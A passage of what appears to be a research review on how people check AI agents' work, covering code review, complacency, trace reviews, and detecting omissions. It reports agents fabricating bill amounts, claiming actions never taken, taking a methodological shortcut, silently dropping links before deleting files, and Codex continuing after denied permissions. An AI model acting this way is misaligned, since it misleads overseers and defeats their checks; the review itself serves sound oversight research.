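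*From Delegation to Action Approval* asked a similar question about reviewing code. Of the developers surveyed, 63% said they compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect diffs, and 53% try to understand the approach behind the changes. Fewer rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). The last figure is much lower than the 39.1% in Salerno and colleagues' survey, perhaps because their option covered any tool, including ordinary programs that scan code for signs of bad structure.

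Both surveys measured how many people use a check, but not how often they use it. Someone who reads one diff in ten can truthfully tick the box for reviewing changes by hand. Other answers to Salerno and colleagues' survey suggest that people's checking varies a lot. Of the 107 people who answered the later questions, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, and 40.2% sometimes let agents run with little monitoring. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything." The interviewee planned to test the result and ship it if it worked.

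The interviews and the survey also differ on how well users understand agents. Almost half the interviewees said they understood agents' behaviour only partly or not at all, whereas 73.0% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. The two groups were different people, and Salerno and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. Still, the interviews are probably the better guide. One interviewee understood what the agent produced but not what went on "under the hood", and a multiple-choice question can easily miss that distinction.

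The difference between the 73.9% and the students' code reading is not good evidence that developers exaggerate. The students were less experienced and had 20 minutes, and neither survey team watched its respondents work. Some doubt is still reasonable, because a 2015 study by Beller and colleagues, cited in *VeeReview* (2026), found that developers test less than they believe.

Careful code review also misses some of what an agent does. An agent may read a password file or delete data while building a form that works well, and the diff won't show it. Most agents can ask for permission before such actions, but people don't always look closely at the requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily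 be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Salerno and colleagues found that people check some of an agent's requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, while a third have become less careful over time. They also cite a 93% approval rate for requests from the agent Claude Code. This could reflect fatigue, but even a careful person would approve most requests if most were harmless.

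One interviewee turned down several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

### Analyses and spreadsheets

A wrong number is usually harder to notice than a broken button in an app, because it looks much like a right one. Passi and Singh observed this problem in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speeds, then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. Its answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", falling within the accepted range because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

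The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Redoing the calculation would not have exposed it, because the correct method gives nearly the same number. With a less typical fly, the shortcut could have produced a badly wrong result.

The laboratory also used a quicker check when the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the plot doesn't show this, something went wrong before the labelling started.

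This works because the researcher knows how flies walk, but it can miss errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks plausible.

Analysts seem to combine these approaches. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) found that people switched between asking what the AI did and asking whether the data made sense. One participant noticed a problem in the code and then confirmed it in the results. The study predates today's agents, but both questions also apply to the fly analyses.

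The biologists were unusually well placed to check the agents' work. They were building tests for agents, so they had set the accepted ranges in advance and had reason to study the agents' records. Their experience shows what careful checking can find, but it is weak evidence of how much checking a busy analyst would do.

Spreadsheets make the method harder to see because each cell displays a value and hides the formula behind it. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues first gave eight people an agent that worked in steps and highlighted the cells it changed. Four of them said they still couldn't see the logic behind the new values. They could click on a cell to read its formula, but this was impractical across a large range.

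Sabouri and colleagues had 16 people, mostly graduate students with a few financial analysts, try two agents. One made all its changes and summarised them at the end. The other, called PISTA, paused at each step and could show the formula it had used and the cells it had read from. Before starting, 69% said they double-check AI calculations by hand, but only six people used PISTA's display of formulas and source cells. Some of the others may instead have checked the cells directly or found the agent's written explanation sufficient.

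Users don't necessarily check an agent's work more closely when it pauses at each step. One participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Whether that was a mistake depends on how reliable PISTA was, and participants completed only about half of the task requirements with either agent.

Office work can also contain errors that a reviewer can't find by reading only the finished file. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers in several occupations. Agents that struggled to read amounts from scanned bills sometimes made up data to finish the task. A reviewer could catch this by checking the amounts against a few of the bills. The agents in that study are now old, and it compared how the work was done rather than how people reviewed it. Researchers seem to have paid less attention to how office workers check the reports and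 other documents they delegate.

### Are reviewers becoming complacent?

If agents make developers complacent, their code reviews should become less careful after they start using agents. Two studies looked for this change in AIDev, a dataset introduced by *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). The dataset holds more than 456,000 pull requests by agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it is added to a project.

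Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found no evidence that agents made developers' reviews laxer. The study followed 669 developers across 103 projects before and after they adopted agents, along with 228 control developers in projects with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Awan estimated the effect of agents by subtracting the change among the controls from the change among the adopters.

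This is good evidence that agents did not cause the whole trend. It is weaker evidence that they have no effect, because some developers in the control group may have used AI without leaving a trace in the project, and this could have made their reviews laxer too.

Awan also found that pull request descriptions grew 77% longer after adoption and that testing increased slightly, and concludes that developers put more work into documentation and testing. But agents often write these descriptions, so the added length may not reflect more work by developers. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found no broad change in testing after projects adopted AI.

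Automation could make reviewers less careful even without agents. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) examined projects that adopted a service that runs checks automatically. In Pandas and Spark, where people had regularly reviewed test code, they did so less after the change. In three other projects, people had rarely reviewed test code even before it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the other study of AIDev, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Awan's. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. They approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not just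 become more lenient with everyone.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, where reviewers look less closely after many uneventful approvals. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust good code would approve more of it but still inspect it just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. If agents' code improved during 2025, careful reviewers would also have commented less and approved more, because they would have found less to criticize.

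Reviewers also took longer to respond, with the typical wait rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a pull request spent waiting for attention, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Without one, they can't tell whether reviewers stopped looking for mistakes or found fewer because there were fewer to find.

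## Catching mistakes in delivered work

In experiments, researchers already know which work is faulty, so they can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. The review records that Yu and colleagues studied don't allow this. When nothing pointed to a fault, participants typically caught about half of the mistakes or fewer.

### Four steps to a fix

Suppose an agent writes code that adds up what a club member owes, and the code ignores refunds. To catch this, the reviewer has to suspect that refunds might be a problem, locate the fault by testing a refund or reading that part of the code, confirm that the total is wrong, and correct it. A reviewer can fail at any of these steps.

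*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this billing task and five others to see where people fail. Its 36 participants, most with intermediate Python skills, worked with a coding agent that edited their file directly. They all had to run automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Each participant got two correct pieces of code, two that failed the checks, and two with a silent defect, which the checks did not detect.

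Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The table shows how far they got.

| Step | What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Suspect | Checked a specific risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| Locate | Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Confirm | Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Correct | Fixed it | 26 |

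They fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.

Most failures came at the first step. People relied on the required checks alone in only six cases. In 23 others, they also ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Neither was likely to reveal the missing refunds, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. One participant who caught a defect noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, so they tested that.

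Fewer participants failed at the later steps. In five cases participants investigated a plausible risk that wasn't the actual problem, and in another five they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. In four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect (an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they didn't), although some of that time was presumably spent on the fix itself. They were seldom aware that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

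After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks led them to recognise the defect more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

People are much better at finding and fixing a fault when they know it exists. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course who used an AI assistant to write short C programs. When the assistant's code was correct, the researchers' system usually planted a small bug in it, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. Failing tests then alerted the students. Of the students whose first code from the assistant contained a planted bug and who edited that code by hand,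 92% got the program working before asking the AI for anything else. Students who chose to edit may already have spotted the bug, so this figure may overstate how easily other students could have fixed it. Still, it suggests that even beginners can often find and fix a small bug once they know it is there. Similarly, the participants whom Oertel and colleagues told to search for mutations found 80% of those in chat-assisted code.

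### Answers from a web agent

Many delegated tasks have no automatic checks, and the reviewer gets an answer and a record of how the agent reached it, called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can use traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and runs code. Its trace lists its plan and actions alongside screenshots.

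In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Among finished attempts, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

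It was not always clear what counted as a mistake. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted to handle this differently. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough." Others changed what they wanted after seeing the results, for example by adding dishes to the order. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that people will have to keep reviewing such work even as agents improve, because they can't settle every choice in advance when they make a request.

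The second study tested three shorter ways to present the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For each design, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. The specification took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of these differences.

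People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can visit the right website and still misread the price, and a flowchart of its steps won't show the mistake.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. A tick, question mark or cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser.

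| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each trace. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new one, which accounts for the whole improvement. So the redesign seems to have helped people find errors faster without helping them find more. The time saving is also uncertain, because the sample is small and the confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect.

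The higher confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look again. The ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

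Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two traces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so the ordinary detection rate could be lower than 13 in 24.

### Plans that looked fine

An agent that shows its plan before acting gives people a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study led from Delft University of Technology, tested how well this works with 248 people recruited online. An agent running GPT-3.5 planned six everyday tasks, with flaws in three of the plans, and carried them out in a simulation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to edit the plans, supervise each step as the agent acted, do both, or do neither.

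Editing the plan helped most with a request to make two currency exchanges. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange when nobody edited the plan. With editing, only 10% to 13% of participants got both exchanges done, even though a tutorial had explained this limit.

Supervising each step of an agent's work on a trip to Japan improved the results. The agent's plan was sound, but it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the trip right for 3% to 6% of participants when it acted unsupervised, and for 22% to 23% when they supervised it. Most participants who supervised the agent still let the wrong itinerary through.

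People also damaged plans that had nothing wrong with them. When the task was to set a weekday alarm and change it for Thursdays, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan, but only 75% to 82% when people could edit the plan. Across all six tasks, the success rate was about the same with no involvement (54%) as with both kinds of involvement (56%). Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

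Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Those who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the sound ones, so their trust was unrelated to whether a plan was good. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people by seeming plausible, since they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine."

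This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers counted a plan for paying off a credit card as flawed even though the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help. People who trusted that plan to produce a correct outcome were usually right. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, whose plans probably contain fewer mistakes.

### Data analyses and reports

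*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-written claims about data. Ninety people whose jobs involve data analysis judged ten statements about visits to an online shop. The researchers had planted errors in four of the statements. Two misreported a correct result, for instance by turning "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times higher." The other two left out a filter, so a figure for customers of all ages appeared as a figure for those aged 45 to 70.

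Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The table gives the average ratings.

| What came with the statement | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps of the analysis, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People with nothing to check against tended to believe everything, and rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. Having code made people doubt the wrong statements more, but only enough to bring their average rating to the middle of the scale. One participant with code, apparently unaware of the errors, wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs."

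The red marks worked much better, but readers didn't have to suspect or locate the errors themselves. The marks were also always right, so this experiment shows that people will believe an accurate checker, but not whether they would question a mistaken one. The ratings can't be converted into detection rates, because someone who gives a wrong statement a 0 may have spotted the error or may just be unsure.

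*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' naturally occurring errors. These shares are low partly because the lead agent caught many of its own mistakes. Of the errors that got past whoever made them, the person often caught about as many as the lead agent did. Agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person could check whether results made physical sense. The agents also caught some of the person's slips, including a wrong data folder.

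Reviewers sometimes can't understand an analysis well enough to find a mistake. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) recorded 32 occasions when biologists could not tell what an agent had done, which default settings it had used or what state the analysis was in. They consulted the agent's explanation 50 times and its code 31 times.

In other cases there may be no clear mistake to find. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas analysed the same data and reached different results. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then examined 40 of these analyses, with three reviewers for each. In 31 of them, at least two reviewers found no major methodological error. Those reviewers may well have been right, since analysts can often defend several different choices. But a client who receives only one analysis won't know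 that another agent could have reached a different result by equally acceptable methods.

There is less evidence on written reports. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied security analysts who reviewed an AI system's draft verdicts on possible attacks. In seven cases, the system labeled something malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Six were judgment calls. In the seventh, the system was clearly wrong, because it described malware as being on the company's computer when the malware had only appeared in a reference link. The paper treats this correction as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. However, a wrongly accepted verdict would have looked like agreement, so the disagreements can't show how many errors analysts missed.

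Long reports are also harder to use in experiments, because reviewers describe problems in their own words. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a test of whether an AI auditor helps researchers find errors in an agent-written paper. The test needed a separate scoring guide to match the researchers' comments to errors. The short researched answers from Magentic-UI are probably the closest thing to a report with a clear detection rate, though nobody planted the errors in them.

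### What people do after seeing an error

Noticing an error may make people more careful with the next delivery, but the effect may not last. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily be misleading. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

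Errors also affect whether people want to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts were wrong, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

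The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten examples, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the examples, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one error and five, their bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Some caution was reasonable, because ten examples are a small sample and success also depended on the participant's prompt. Errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, although the researchers had expected them to.

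Anthis and colleagues made every error in their experiment obvious, but a reviewer learns only from the errors she notices. If an agent gets three jobs in ten wrong and she catches only one of them, it will seem to her to get one in ten wrong, and she may rely on it more than she should. The experiment measured people's willingness to use a tool, not how carefully they check its output.

### When mistakes become rare

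Better agents make fewer mistakes, which could make the remaining ones harder to catch. Similarly, psychologists studying visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-rays of bags, when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. People seem to stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to call something a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported the effect in 2005, and a later paper reported it in newly trained airport screeners. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), a paper on AI systems that pass some decisions to people, cites both.

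The effect also appears when people label data. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one test, they missed more than half the targets when only 10% of items were targets. Combining several people's judgments reduced most kinds of error, but not these misses.

The following figures are purely illustrative. They show what a similar effect could do to the review of an agent's work.

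| | Earlier agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty deliveries | 10 | 4 |
| Share of faulty deliveries caught | 80% | 50% |
| Faulty deliveries caught | 8 | 2 |
| Faulty deliveries that get through | 2 | 2 |

The better agent makes 60% fewer faulty deliveries, but the same number get past the reviewer. Reviewing also becomes less rewarding, because she now catches one faulty delivery for every 50 deliveries she checks, down from one in every 12 or 13. If she had still caught 80% of the faulty deliveries, she would have missed fewer than one per 100 checked, on average.

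Nobody seems to have tested whether the low-prevalence effect occurs when people review agents' work. A direct test would be to give reviewers the same faulty deliveries mixed with different amounts of sound work. The effect might be weaker there than in visual search, because developers can take their time and run automated tests, which are no more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare.

If the effect does carry over, the experiments with known faults probably overstate how well reviewers would catch a reliable agent's mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant six pieces of code, four of which were faulty, and half the answers in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were faulty. A developer whose agent makes one mistake in 50 deliveries has much less reason to expect a mistake in any one delivery.

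## Noticing what the agent left out

A reviewer can find a wrong statement by reading closely, but to find an omission she needs a list, on paper or in her head, of what the work should contain. The list has to be independent of the delivered work, because one taken from the agent's own report will lack whatever the report lacks.

### Why absences are hard to see

In experiments from the late 1960s, pigeons learned when a lighted key would bring a reward. They learned better when the signal for a reward was the presence of a black dot than when it was the dot's absence. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect, and it occurs in people too. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) found that adults solved a task with cards of letters in fewer trials when the cue was a pair of matching letters than when it was the absence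 of such a pair.

These are simple learning tasks, so they only hint at why a reviewer might overlook a missing paragraph. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) offers an explanation that fits reviewing more closely. A shopper who sees a carton of oat milk knows at once that the shop has it. To conclude that the shop has no durians, she must also believe that she would have noticed their strong smell. In experiments with faint images, people are slower and less confident when they judge that nothing is there, even when they are right.

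People notice an omission much more easily when they know exactly what to expect. Anyone who sees I next to K in the alphabet notices that J is missing, because they know where it belongs. For much delegated work, users have only a vague idea of what the result should contain, so a table of 723 web links looks just as complete as a table of 919.

### What can go missing

An unmet requirement is the easiest omission to find, because the user can check the work against the request. If the developer asked for a tournament form with dates and the form has no dates, she will see the omission when she rereads her request.

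A dropped record is harder to notice, because the remaining records look fine. In one task set by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's code turned check-in scans into a list of who had attended each class. The code was supposed to remove duplicate check-ins, but it also dropped people from every class after their first. Only 3 of 12 participants fixed this, yet their average confidence in the code was 4.1 out of 5.

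Sometimes the missing item is a test. In another task, the agent's code was supposed to combine overlapping class times, but it also combined back-to-back classes. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed the fault. The wrong comparison in the code was an error of commission, but it got through because the supplied checks didn't include a class that started just as another ended.

An agent may also leave a source unread. Suppose it has to summarise complaints from 40 customer emails, but six of the emails contain only a scanned letter it can't open. The summary may read well, and readers won't be able to tell from it that six customers' complaints are missing.

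Finally, an agent can skip a step without mentioning it in its summary. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, an article from August 2026, describes eight agents that each converted a different code repository to the same file format. All eight finished and reported success. None had updated the shared tracking document with all eight results, because each was careful not to touch the others' work. Their user noticed the omission only when reading the eight reports together.

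### How often agents omit things, and who notices

There seems to be no good estimate of how often agents leave out part of a task without saying so. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about delegated work, and found 6,623 reported failures. In 10.3% of them the agent had reported an action it never took, and in 4.5% it had stopped before the task was done. One user later found that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. These percentages are shares of complaints rather than of tasks, and they don't include omissions that users never noticed.

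Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users descriptions of failures. Users tended to expect the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice. They rated falsely reported actions as both serious and hard to notice, but considered stopping early fairly minor. Users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did users who had not experienced it but found it plausible. This may be because people know they have experienced a failure only if they noticed it.

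Medicine has better figures, from studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A scribe does a narrower job than an agent, but the doctor still has to review finished work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote for the same 142 consultations. A panel of AI models confirmed at least one omission in 87 notes (15%). In three earlier audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

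Such counts depend heavily on the standard reviewers apply. With different review instructions, the share of the scribes' notes with something reportable ranged from 28% to 96.5%. A good note can also be short, so leaving a fact out isn't always an error.

Doctors sometimes catch omissions about as often as wrong statements. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, between a quarter and a third of each.

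Four flawed drafts are too few to settle the question, but the result is evidence against the idea that people always find omissions harder to notice. It could also fit Mazor's account, because a doctor who has answered hundreds of similar messages may have a precise idea of what a reply should contain. This is less likely when someone delegates an unfamiliar job.

### Highlighting the gaps

In 2024 the consulting firm Accenture and MIT published an experiment on whether highlighting helps people find errors and omissions. The 140 participants were all research professionals at Accenture (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, they had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT's drafts and the prompts behind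 them, and could use as much of the drafts as they liked.

One group saw plain text. A second saw likely errors marked in orange and, below each draft, a blue list of material from the prompt that the draft left out. The third saw all this plus purple highlights on text that was probably correct. The tool was hypothetical, so the researchers prepared the highlights partly with software and partly by hand.

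| | No highlights | Likely errors and omissions | Likely errors, omissions and correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | (baseline) | no significant difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | (baseline) | no significant difference | 61% |

People without highlights also missed 31% more errors than the other groups in the first task and 10% more in the second. These percentages are relative, so 31% more could mean about 13 missed errors instead of 10, or about 66 instead of 50.

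The 17% is striking because these participants had the prompts, which listed what the drafts should cover. Presumably few of them compared the two line by line. Even people who saw the missing material printed below the draft detected only about half of it, although some may have decided that an item wasn't worth adding. Also highlighting the correct text made people take much longer and didn't appear to help them detect omissions. Afterwards, the three groups rated their awareness of the errors to look for nearly the same, so there is little sign that the highlights taught people to find omissions by themselves.

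*CARE* (2026) later tested flags generated by software. Three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of medical documents, some with flags for possible omissions and some without. All three found more of the true omissions with the flags. They marked only 52% of what the software flagged, and the rest may have been false alarms or details they considered unimportant. With only three participants, the study shows little more than that the idea is worth a larger trial.

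### AI reviewers miss omissions too

Language models have been poor at finding omissions, which limits how well software can flag them. Fox and colleagues took clinical notes they had checked against transcripts, then removed one fact from some and added or altered one fact in others. GPT-5.4 scored each flawed note and its intact original. Across eight ways of asking, it scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

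*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap for two small models that checked lists of valid answers. They caught 71% and 86% of the planted wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the planted omissions. A larger model found 37.5% of the omissions, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions per complete list.

Fox and colleagues argue that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check. GPT-5.4 did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. With one prompt of this kind, it flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. With the best of the simpler designs, the two figures were almost the same, at 8% and 6.5%. Telling the model to make a list wasn't enough by itself, because the same prompt did little better than chance when the model had to answer without reasoning first.

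Even the better method missed most omissions, and it failed when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so current ones may do better.

### The 474 deleted files

The article about the eight agents mainly covers a different job from the same night, 17 July, when its author had an agent clean up a folder of personal notes. The agent copied the bookmarks from the notes into one table, deleted 474 files, and wrote a thorough report on what the files had contained and which few it had kept.

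The owner found the report convincing but checked the work anyway. The number of deleted files was right. The owner looked for four of the files that the agent had kept, and they were still there. The owner also compared about eight of the new table's 723 rows with the notes they came from, and they matched. The owner concluded that the deletions were correct.

Later that night, a separately written program extracted the links again and found 196 more. The first extraction had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes had more than one. The missing links made up 21% of the corrected table's 919 rows. The owner could recover them because Git, which stored earlier versions of the folder, still held the deleted files.

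None of the owner's checks could have exposed this. The number of deleted files didn't indicate how many links they held, and the four surviving files were no evidence about the deleted ones. The eight rows came from notes with a single link, which the program handled correctly. The owner knew the table's row count, 723, but had no count of the links in the notes to compare it with.

Checking those rows more carefully, or checking more rows, would not have revealed the missing ones, because a sample of the output can't include them. Someone who opens a note to verify its row might happen to see a second link there, but only because they are looking at the source. No row leads back to a note that the program skipped entirely.

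### How many source items to check

The owner could instead have picked notes at random and checked whether the table included all their links. If a share *p* of the source items is missing from the output, a random sample of *n* source items will include at least one missing item with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 10% of the items are missing from the output, the chance that all eight sampled items are present is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%. A user who checks eight items will then find at least one missing about 57% of the time.

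| Share of source items missing | Chance that 8 items reveal it | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 14 |
| 10% | 57% | 29 |
| 5% | 34% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 299 |

In the bookmark case, if the 90 notes with lost links were all among the 474 deleted files, 19% of those files were affected, and checking eight at random would have had about an 81% chance of revealing the problem. If the 723 rows came from 723 separate notes, 12% of the notes were affected, and the chance would have been about 65%. Either chance is good for a check that takes roughly the same effort.

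The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses items at random. If she takes the first eight notes in a folder, they may all be old and simple. It also assumes that she recognises every missing item in her sample. If she recognises only half of them, a 10% gap is as hard to find as a 5% one.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the work is complete. If none of 29 sampled items is missing, a gap of 10% or more is unlikely, but a gap of 1% is entirely possible. That may be fine for bookmarks, but someone has to check every allergy in a patient's record, because one missing entry could do serious harm. Where a program can easily recognise the items, as it can with links, it can compare all of them instead of a sample.

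### A procedure for finding omissions

Nobody seems to have tested the following four steps together, but each would have helped in at least one of these cases.

1. Write the requirements before reading the output. The list should cover the sources the agent has to use, the records that have to survive and the unusual cases that have to work. People who read the draft first may let it decide what belongs in the result. In the Accenture experiment, 60% to 80% of the text that participants submitted was identical to ChatGPT's. The list also has to be current. The owner of the bookmarks had old project notes that listed fourteen repositories still to convert, but some of those were by then empty and the notes lacked several new ones.

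2. Reconcile the counts. Count the items in the source and in the output, and explain any difference. The count has to be of the thing that matters, which for the bookmarks was links and not files. Equal counts aren't proof, because a wrong link in place of a right one leaves the total unchanged.

3. Sample from source to output. Pick source items at random and trace each one to where it should have ended up. It is also worth adding a few awkward items on purpose, such as a note with two links or a member who attended two classes. If a program does the comparison, it should not reuse the agent's extraction code, which would repeat the same mistake.

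4. Ask what was not done. A general question may only get the agent's original report again, with the same gap in it. It is probably better to go through the list and ask, for each item, whether the agent handled it and where the evidence is. With the eight conversions, "does the tracking document now show all eight results?" would have been enough.

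## Fluent and polished output as a misleading sign of correctness

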